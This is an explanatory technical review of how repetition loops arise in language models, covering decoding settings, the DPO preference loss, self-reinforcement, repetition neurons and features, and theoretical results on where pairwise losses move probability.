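# Repetition loops in language models after preference fine-tuning

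## How language models produce text and how preference fine-tuning changes them

A repetition loop occurs when a language model repeatedly produces the same token, phrase or passage, usually until a length limit stops the output. Loops appear in lists, structured data and the long reasoning that many models now write before answering. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 officially recognised constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all Volans, a southern constellation. The model looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt with default sampling settings and its reasoning mode off.

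Models of this kind are trained in several stages, and one of the last is often preference fine-tuning. In this stage, the model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred (the chosen answer) and one marked worse (the rejected answer). The list alone is not enough to tell whether this stage caused the run of Volans, because every training stage affects the finished model, and the settings that turn its probabilities into text also affect the output.

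### From probabilities to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. A program called the decoder picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-text token, and the output ends when the decoder picks it. In a loop it never does, or not for a very long time, so the output runs on to the limit.

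The simplest way to choose the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* present it as an approximation, one that takes little computation, to finding the most probable output as a whole. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same output each time.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes those probabilities to roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

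In nucleus sampling, or top-p, the decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their total reaches a threshold such as 0.9, discards the rest and samples from what remains. This usually removes nonsense, but Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that when a single token reaches the threshold on its own, the decoder discards all the others, so a nearly certain token becomes certain. Suppose the token that continues a loop has probability 0.93 at every step. Plain sampling then has about an even chance of leaving the loop within ten tokens, while top-p with a threshold of 0.9 can never leave it. Probabilities that high are not unusual inside a loop, because each repetition tends to make the next one more probable, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

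### Three stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss but trains the model on example answers to prompts. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of six Arabic-centred models, applies the loss only to the assistant's side of each conversation and ends each conversation with an end-of-text token that the model must learn to predict. SFT therefore teaches the model to stop as well as to answer, but it includes no examples marked as bad.

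Preference fine-tuning uses choices between answers to train a language model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop the reward model and train on the pairs of answers directly. Its method, DPO, became the standard pairwise loss, which depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. In the paper's procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and human labellers choose between them. Pairs written by the model being trained are called on-policy. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, and pairs from another source are called off-policy.

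The preference stage can be very small compared with the other training stages. The *Jais 3* models trained on about 41 billion tokens in SFT and then on roughly 11,000 preference examples each. Even a small stage can still do damage. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO caught on only after practitioners found the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

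### The DPO loss

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and for anything longer than a few words it is a large negative number. A hundred tokens at probability 0.5 each give about −69. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. For either answer $y$, let $s(y)$ be the amount by which training has shifted its log-probability:

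$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training pairs, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

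The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The loss uses it to measure how far training has moved each answer's probability, whatever its starting value. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the difference between the two answers' shifts. It comes from the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO, where it sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift reduces the loss by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

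A worked case with $\beta = 0.1$ shows what the formula leaves open.

| State of training | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Gap relative to reference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (model equals reference) | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −35 | −52 | 15 | 0.201 |
| Both fall | −45 | −62 | 15 | 0.201 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the bottom row the chosen answer has become about 148 times less likely than it was before training. The loss still fell because the rejected answer's log-probability dropped by 20, while the chosen answer's dropped by only 5.

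*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites several earlier works in which the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers tended to decrease during training, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in a real language model that both can fall while the loss improves. The fall in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. It can happen even though each training step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, because the two answers share the network's parameters and often many of their words. Pushing the rejected answer down can therefore lower the chosen answer's probability too.

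Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the reference model and $\beta$ do not prevent this. They prove that in a simplified setting, where no answer appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter, some models that minimize the loss give almost all their probability to answers absent from the training data. A higher $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a model without changing where training ends up. Real networks share parameters across answers, and real training stops early, so the proof shows that the loss allows this outcome, but not how often it occurs.

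The probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so any probability lost by both the chosen and rejected answers goes to other outputs. Under certain conditions, it goes mainly to the output the model already ranked most likely, which is known as the squeezing effect. The lost probability may go to a repeated phrase, but it may also go to a harmless paraphrase of the chosen answer, so likelihood displacement alone is not evidence of looping.

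An early example of a loop from a pairwise loss came from a simpler baseline that DPO improved on. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, with no limit on either change. Asked to summarise a forum post about a relationship, the model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" scores of times, even at temperature 1, where loops should be rarest. They blamed the unconstrained push against the rejected answer. DPO instead multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as the pair comes into the right order. In the table above, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 once the gap is 15.

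### Kinds of repetition

The simplest case is a token loop, in which a single token repeats, as in a run of "when". A phrase loop repeats a longer unit. Lazaridis and colleagues found the larger Gemma 4 models stuck on fragments such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no." while trying to recall the episodes of a television series. The Volans list is a looser phrase loop. Its numbering advances while the content stays the same, so a search for exact repeats of a whole line would miss it.

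In circling, the model keeps returning to one idea but words it differently each time. When Lazaridis and colleagues let the larger models write for longer, they saw models revisit a single uncertain fact for thousands of tokens, which they call doom looping. *Jais 3* instead uses "doom loop" for verbatim repetition that continues until the token budget runs out, so figures for doom loops from different papers may not measure the same thing.

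Circling can also turn into a phrase loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, attempted a competition problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. The model began sensibly, then derived the same fact about the words several times, and finally repeated one statement about them until the end.

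Repetition loops are distinct from long-windedness. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but the small models' answers stayed much longer than those of the larger model they had learned from. Length and repetition can also move in opposite directions. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measured both in dialogue models they trained for work with autistic children. Their untuned starting model averaged 27 tokens per reply, with a repetition rate of 0.82% for four-token sequences. After SFT and DPO, replies averaged 18 tokens and the repetition rate rose to 4.13%.

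Stock phrases are also distinct from loops. A model may open half of its answers with the same phrase and never repeat itself within any of them. That habit is visible only across many answers, whereas a loop is visible in one. The two are easy to confuse because the same method has been used against both. *Jais 3* describes Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which other researchers devised to suppress overused phrases and later used against loops.

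Some repetition is what the user asked for. As a control, *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) has models describe an image and then repeat a given word exactly ten times. A correct answer ends in ten identical tokens, which a poorly designed loop detector would flag.

### Creating, exposing or removing loops

Preference fine-tuning might create loops in a model that had no particular tendency towards them, or it might remove loops that earlier training left behind. It might also expose an existing tendency, for instance by making the model more likely to enter a loop that it would always have struggled to leave. Telling these apart requires comparing the same model from just before and just after preference fine-tuning, on the same prompts and with the same decoding settings.

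Results from Lai and colleagues come close to showing that DPO can create a repetition problem rather than expose an existing one. On their test of 182 dialogues, the SFT model had a repetition rate of 0.98%, and DPO raised it to 4.13%. The DPO model also gave a much lower probability to the end-of-text token at the point where the reference reply ended, which is consistent with replies that run on and repeat. But SimPO, a pairwise loss that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over length, lowered the rate to 0.36% on the same training pairs, so the increase under DPO was not a general consequence of training on preferences. These figures also measure repeated four-token sequences in short replies, which is much weaker evidence than loops that run to a limit. And a low rate after SFT does not prove that the tendency was absent. The SFT model might have looped just as readily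 on harder prompts or at a lower temperature, in which case DPO exposed the problem.

Loops are common even in models where preference fine-tuning cannot be the cause. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops over number sequences persist in base models, which have had only pretraining, as well as in instruction-tuned ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pipis and colleagues found loops in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding, compared with 4% of QwQ-32B's.

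*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that DPO sharply reduced repetition in a deployed system when the rejected answers were themselves repetitive. The largest before-and-after comparison is in *Jais 3*, which tested six models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters at deliberately low temperatures. The average loop rate fell from 13.8% after SFT to 1.2% after the preference stage. Both works used training pairs that targeted repetition. DPO compares whole answers, while FTPO compares single tokens at the point where a loop begins. These results show that preference training can reduce loops when designed to do so, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary pairs about helpfulness or tone affect looping.

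SFT cannot account for all of the 13.8% either. The average loop rate was already 8.2% just before SFT, and the whole family derives from models that had already been post-trained once, so part of the tendency may predate every stage that *Jais 3* measured.

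## Experiments on how a repetition loop starts and sustains itself

Earlier training makes a model more or less prone to loops before preference fine-tuning begins. Researchers have studied this tendency mostly in small models under greedy decoding, by measuring the probability of each token as a passage repeats. These measurements help separate how easily a model enters a loop from how hard the loop is to escape, whereas a count of looping outputs combines the two.

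### Self-reinforcement

The standard measurements come from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Human writers in this collection write the same sentence twice in a row only about 0.02% of the time. The model readily repeated sentences, and under greedy decoding it wrote one sentence about the age of a lunar crater and then stated the crater's location repeatedly until the output ended.

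Xu and colleagues created the repetition themselves. They pasted a sentence up to 100 times in a row, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of tokens were already more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability and the share of tokens that greedy decoding would have picked both rose with further copies, then levelled off. The effect also appeared in the random strings, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense.

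When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also reached higher maximum probabilities as the sentences were repeated. Greedy decoding tends to produce such high-probability sentences. This result is a correlation, since likely sentences also differ from unlikely ones in vocabulary and subject, but it gives a reason to watch any training stage that makes a model more confident in its own phrasing.

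The model in these experiments was tiny by current standards and was trained on little but an encyclopedia, but the central finding has held up. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, saw the probability of the repeated tokens rise from cycle to cycle in three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, pasted a sentence ten times after a passage of real text and found the same quick rise to a ceiling in a Llama model that they had pruned by deleting part of the network. Neither group repeated the comparison of likely and unlikely sentences.

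Mahaut and Franzon also found that self-reinforcement does not fully explain how loops begin. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue greedily. It went on to repeat itself in 82% of cases. They then built a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated passage twice, so that the model produced the same loop by copying. With these prompts, the probabilities started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, as Xu and colleagues would predict. In the spontaneous loops, the probabilities were high from the first cycle. Part of this difference comes from selection, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only the natural prompts that had led to loops. Still, a model can apparently assign high probabilities to the text of a loop before there is any repetition to reinforce.

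### Entry, persistence and escape mass

Lee and colleagues put the distinction between starting and continuing into a formula. They treat generation as a process that moves from one short context to the next, where some contexts belong to a loop. The loop entry risk, $R_T$, is the probability that generation reaches one of those contexts within $T$ tokens. Loop persistence, $\rho$, is the probability at each step that it stays among them. Their bound on the probability of a degenerate output is

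$$P(\text{degenerate}) \;\le\; R_T \cdot \bar{\rho}^{\,\ell}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the highest persistence of any context in the loop and $\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps the loop must last before the output counts as degenerate. Halving the entry risk halves the bound. Persistence is raised to the power $\ell$, so a modest change in it can matter far more.

Persistence in turn depends on how the decoder's candidates divide at each step:

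$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

Here $a$ is the loop mass, the total probability of candidate tokens that continue the loop, and $e$ is the escape mass, the total probability of candidates that would leave it. Both totals include only tokens the decoder can pick, so the escape mass is zero when nucleus sampling has discarded every alternative.

Suppose the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, with a loop mass of 0.90 and an escape mass of 0.10. The chance of staying in the loop for twenty steps is $0.90^{20}$, or about 12%. If the loop mass rises to 0.98 and the escape mass falls to 0.02, the chance becomes $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. A small change in the probability at each step therefore makes a twenty-step loop more than five times as likely.

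The formula makes two simplifications that matter for real loops. It gives each output one chance to settle into a loop, but a model that leaves a loop can fall back in, so the true rate can exceed the bound. It also describes a context by its last few tokens, which are the same on the third repetition as on the thirtieth, so it misses self-reinforcement, in which the model becomes more likely to continue a loop as the repetitions accumulate. If the escape mass starts at 0.10 and halves every five steps, the chance of a loop lasting twenty steps is about 38%, compared with 12% if the escape mass stays at 0.10, and the chance of never leaving is more than a third. With any constant escape mass above zero, the model would eventually leave the loop.

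Training can also make a model start repeating itself less often without making it less likely to continue once it has started. Xu and colleagues tested ScaleGrad, an earlier method that favours tokens not yet in the text. It cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy output from 44.2% to 23.0%, but when they pasted repeated sentences into the context, the probability of repeating them again still rose with almost every copy. After they trained the model directly on pasted repeats with a penalty, this probability fell with each copy, so training can reverse self-reinforcement. Preference fine-tuning could likewise change either tendency without the other, and measuring only the loop rate would not show which had changed.

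Lee and colleagues tested how much a repetition loop depends on what happens when it starts. They generated 1,000 continuations of Wikipedia passages with an unpruned Llama model and, in those that looped, found where the repeated pattern first began to recur. At that point they replaced two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let it continue as before. The share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9.

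The greedy result is more convincing than the sampling result. Without the two new tokens, greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loop exactly, so they must account for the whole drop. With sampling, a second attempt from the same point would have come out differently anyway, and Lee and colleagues report no control in which they resampled without changing the tokens. They also did not try changing two tokens elsewhere, so the test does not establish that the onset is uniquely sensitive. About four in ten of the greedy loops came back, so for those prompts the problem was evidently not limited to the tokens that were replaced.

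### Heads, neurons and features

A language model becomes more certain with each repetition, even though it learned to predict human text. Most explanations start from the mechanisms it uses for copying. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network of neurons, which transforms that information.

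*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that continue patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. This is useful when a name recurs in an article. In a loop, every token has an earlier occurrence to match, and each repetition adds another.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which removing induction heads destroyed most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In other experiments it describes, researchers removed heads starting with those that seemed to copy least, and copying ability declined almost steadily, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute something. These experiments measured learning from the prompt, not loops. According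 to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and colleagues propose a more direct link to loops, which they say occur when induction heads dominate the output logits and leave the other heads little influence.

Mahaut and Franzon's analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model suggests that induction-style copying may take over a loop that something else started. They converted each attention head's output into a prediction and checked whether it favoured the token that continued the cycle. Two heads did so in both spontaneous loops and loops produced by copying prompts. In the spontaneous loops, the effect of these two heads peaked abruptly at the second cycle, when the text first contained enough repetition to copy, while many other heads weakly favoured the loop throughout. This contrast was much fainter in the smallest model. The analysis observed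 the heads without switching any off.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) intervened more directly on neurons. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly two to three billion parameters, then compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons whose activity increased most "repetition neurons". The last layer had the most of these neurons, with a second, smaller peak in the middle of the network.

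They then took 100 new looping texts per model and set these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and switching off randomly chosen neurons had a smaller effect. In the opposite test, they raised the neurons' activity partway through 100 texts that had not looped, and many began to loop. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then started copying text from before the intervention, which looks more like a switch into copying than a simple malfunction.

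Raising the activation of random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. So a loop that appears after a change to a network, including fine-tuning, is weak evidence that the change touched a repetition mechanism, because general disturbance can also cause loops. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and leave the rest unexplained. They also found that the layers holding these neurons overlapped with the layers holding induction heads in Gemma, but not much in Pythia or Llama. The 2026 survey reports that later causal analysis places the neurons downstream of induction heads, where they amplify the copying signal. This could be true even when the two sit in different layers.

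A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so other groups have looked for repetition in features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, has learned to pick out. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified candidate features one at a time and labelled those that made the output repetitive enough as repetition features. Amplifying these features therefore increases repetition by definition, so the better evidence is that turning them down reduced it.

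Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, avoided that circularity. They collected outputs in which Qwen3-8B had begun repeating endlessly without being prompted to, and compared feature activity at the first and last occurrence of the same token. The activity of some features rose sharply when the repetition began and stayed high, but remained near zero in ordinary answers. Suppressing these features in loop-prone outputs reduced repetition, and amplifying them in normal outputs induced it.

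Harmless repetition used the same features as loops, which Deng and colleagues had not expected. The features were also highly active when the model restated a question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice test, so they decided against training the model to suppress them. Training that weakened all copying might stop loops but leave the model unable to quote its user accurately.

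### Repetition in the training data

A model probably learns to copy from its training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the passages in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, then split each dataset into six parts of equal length. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part and measured the share of two-word sequences in its greedy output that were repeats. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The output was also more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

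Repetitive passages may differ from others in subject and style, so Li and colleagues next trained on the complete datasets but randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention heads. The model then had to predict the next word without using those phrases. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the percentage of repeated two-word sequences.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
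|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 |

Hiding random tokens reduced repetition somewhat, but hiding repeated tokens reduced it far more. Hiding repeats also raised the model's perplexity on Wikitext-103, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the control. Human writing contains repetition, so a model that cannot use it predicts less well. Li and colleagues found that hiding an earlier mention lowered the probability of words tied to the passage's topic but hardly affected grammatical words such as articles and conjunctions. Models apparently learn to copy because topics recur, and Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning to do so.

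Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two instruction datasets, an experiment more relevant to preference training. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in the model's output were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which contains little repetition, lowered this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning on a dataset they built from Wikipedia text, with about twice as much repetition, raised it to 54.1%. A mixture of the two gave 41.6%. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the kind of text they teach the model to write, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, it shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can greatly reduce repetition or increase it, which is one reason to compare a preference-tuned model with its SFT version rather than its base model.

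Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 pretrained models. Each run started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, given only the last two, until the sequence settled. Zúñiga measured the share of 96 runs per model that ended with one token repeating forever. This share differed sharply between models of similar size trained on the same corpus, the Pile. It was 43% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 5% for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million, and the pattern in both families held at larger sizes.

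Larger GPT-Neo models headed for the same token as Pythia, the line break, in more than half of all starts, but they did not stay on it. In this test at least, models trained on the same corpus can tend toward the same token but differ in whether they get stuck on it, which resembles the distinction between entering a loop and staying in it. Vera Zúñiga does not identify the cause of the difference, and notes that the models also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules.

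The test conditions differ greatly from ordinary use. In companion work that Vera Zúñiga cites, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared in four of six models when the context was sixteen tokens instead of two, and a nine-token prefix was enough to change a model's category. Instruction tuning, by contrast, left the category unchanged even where it greatly improved instruction following. This is a hint that some loop-prone structure survives later training, but only under conditions that no user would meet.

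### Models without a preference stage

Nearly all of these experiments used models without preference fine-tuning. Xu et al. and Li et al. trained their models mainly on plain text, and the Pythia models were only pretrained. The experiments confirm that loops can occur without preference fine-tuning, but they don't measure what it changes.

The two studies that used fine-tuned models do not fill this gap. Lee and colleagues tested their methods on both base models and an instruction-tuned Llama model, but with different prompts, so the loop rates cannot be compared. Deng and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B in its chat format but did not trace the repetition features back to an earlier checkpoint. They did observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning the model rarely produces an endless loop, so it gets little signal to avoid them, and loop rates fell only slightly. Preference pairs that developers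 sample at normal settings would presumably also give little signal, because few of the rejected answers would be loops.

None of the groups here measured whether DPO usually acts on entry into a loop, on its persistence, or on neither. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could paste the same repeated sentences into an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it, and record how quickly the escape mass shrinks in each. They could then let both models write freely from the same prompts and count how often each enters a loop.

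## Theory: where a pairwise loss can send probability

Preference fine-tuning changes how the model divides probability among next tokens, which can make loops more or less likely. Nobody can calculate the result for a full-sized network, but a pairwise loss is a short formula, and in small enough models one can work out by hand where it moves probability. These calculations give different answers, mostly depending on how far a change that training makes in one context spreads to others.

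### What counts as a solution

The proof by Fisch and colleagues that the DPO loss lets probability end up outside the training data assumes that each answer has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. No pair then restricts any other, and the loss on each keeps falling toward zero as the gap between its two answers grows, so the total reaches its minimum only when every gap is infinite. Their Proposition 1 puts this as a ratio. At any global minimum, for every pair and any positive $\beta$,

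$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} \to \infty$$

The reference probabilities are fixed and $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ cannot exceed one, so the ratio can become infinite only if $\pi_\theta(y_l)$, the probability of the rejected answer, goes to zero. By Corollary 1, if the reference model gives every answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a model minimizes the loss exactly when every rejected answer has probability zero and every chosen answer has a probability above zero, however small.

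Suppose there are four possible answers, and the only training pair prefers A to B. One model gives A a probability of 0.97, gives B zero, and splits the rest between C and D. Another gives A a probability of one in a million, gives B zero, and gives almost all the rest to C. Both models minimize the pairwise loss. C might be a better answer than A, or it might be one word repeated up to the length limit.

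The corollary describes end points, though, and training has to reach them from the reference model in small steps. If each answer's logit is a separate parameter, gradient descent on this single pair raises A's logit, lowers B's and leaves those of C and D unchanged, so A's probability can only go up. Training would therefore never reach the million-to-one model, even though it is a valid solution. Training can move probability to C only if something connects C to A or B, and in a language model the obvious connection is that different answers use the same words.

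### A model that ends in repetition

To study answers that share words, Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model. It has one score $\theta_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the score is the same at every position in the text. The log-probability of a text $y$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n\log\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$$

where $c(y)$ lists how many times each token occurs in $y$. The chosen and rejected texts have the same length, and every score starts at zero. Each step of gradient descent on the DPO loss then adds a positive multiple of the count difference, $\Delta = c(y_w) - c(y_l)$, to the scores. After any amount of training the scores are therefore $t\Delta$ for some number $t$, which keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

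Suppose the vocabulary has four words (good, film, bad and dull) and the training data is a single pair, with "good good film" as the preferred response and "bad dull film" as the rejected one. The word counts in the preferred response minus those in the rejected one are +2 for "good", 0 for "film", and −1 each for "bad" and "dull". The losses below use $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model as the reference model.

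| $t$ | DPO loss | "good good film" (chosen) | "bad dull film" (rejected) | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.072 | 0.0002 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.017 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.002 | $4\times10^{-11}$ | 0.99 |

The loss falls with every row. The probability of the chosen text rises at first, peaking near $t = 0.8$ at about five times its starting value, and then collapses. By the end, the model writes "good good good", which appears nowhere in the training data, 99% of the time.

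Proposition 2 explains the collapse by proving an upper bound on the chosen text's probability that never rises during training. In this example the bound is $e^{-2t}$. It starts at 1, far above the true probability, so the chosen text's probability can rise early on. At $t = 3$ the bound is 0.0025, and the chosen text's probability is almost equal to it.

Proposition 3 identifies where the probability goes. Let $i$ be the token with the largest count difference, and let $\hat{y} = [i, i, \dots, i]$ be that token repeated $n$ times. Then

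$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}) = t\,k, \qquad k = c(y_w)\cdot\Delta - n\max_j\Delta_j \le 0$$

Here $k = 4 - 6 = -2$, so each unit increase in $t$ makes the chosen text about 7.4 times less likely relative to "good good good".

The result does not depend on the repeated word in the chosen text. Suppose the pair is "a good film" over "a bad film", with a vocabulary of those four words. The only differences are +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the probability again ends up on "good good good", this time at a higher loss. When the loss has fallen to 0.438, "a good film" has a probability of only 0.002, while the earlier chosen text, "good good film", had 0.072 at the same loss. The two answers differ in fewer words than the earlier pair, so the scores of those words must move further to open the same gap. Fisch and colleagues conclude that early stopping is a compromise,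 because by the time training has separated the answers in very different pairs, it may have made the chosen answers in similar pairs improbable.

However, one token must have a larger difference than all the others. If the pair is "good film" over "bad dull", then "good" and "film" tie for the largest difference. Probability spreads evenly over the four two-word texts made from them, so the chosen text's probability rises from 1/16 toward 1/4 without ever falling.

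This is the clearest theoretical case of a pairwise loss creating repetition in a model that had no tendency towards it, since all four words were equally likely at the start. But the bag-of-words model has only one score for "good", so training that favours it as the first word favours it equally as the third. A transformer computes fresh logits for each context, which is the main thing that keeps real language models from behaving this way. After "good good", training on the chosen text directly raises the logit for "film", and nothing in the loss rewards a third "good". A real model can also end its output, whereas every text in the bag-of-words model has the same length.

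Real networks share parameters across contexts, so when training changes probabilities in one context, the change partly carries over to others. This puts them between a model with a separate parameter for every answer, where nothing carries over, and the bag-of-words model, where everything does.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start instead from a single context and ask what happens to all the other tokens when training pushes one token down. In their derivation the network's internal description of the context is fixed, and only the last layer, which converts that description into logits, can learn. A step of size $s$ against token $y$ changes the logit of each token $i$ by

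$$\Delta z_i = s\,\big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability and $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ equals 1 for the token under attack and 0 for the rest. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has.

This follows from the softmax, in which the log-probability of $y$ is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits over all tokens. Training can reduce this log-probability by lowering the logit of $y$ or by increasing the sum, which grows fastest when training raises the logits of the tokens that already contribute most to it.

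Suppose that four tokens have the probabilities in the first column of the table, and training takes one step of size 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The push against D raises A's logit by 0.70, B's by 0.20 and C's by 0.09. A's probability rises by about 0.10. D's probability was only 0.01, so more than nine tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, which may have been good alternatives. A push against A instead raises the probability of all the other tokens and flattens the distribution.

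For a small step, the update implies a simple rule for which tokens gain. A token other than $y$ becomes more likely only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

When the target is D, the right-hand side is 0.53, and only A is above it. When the target is A, the right-hand side is negative, so every other token gains. The more the model concentrates its probability on one token, and the less likely the target was, the harder it is for any token except the most likely one to gain.

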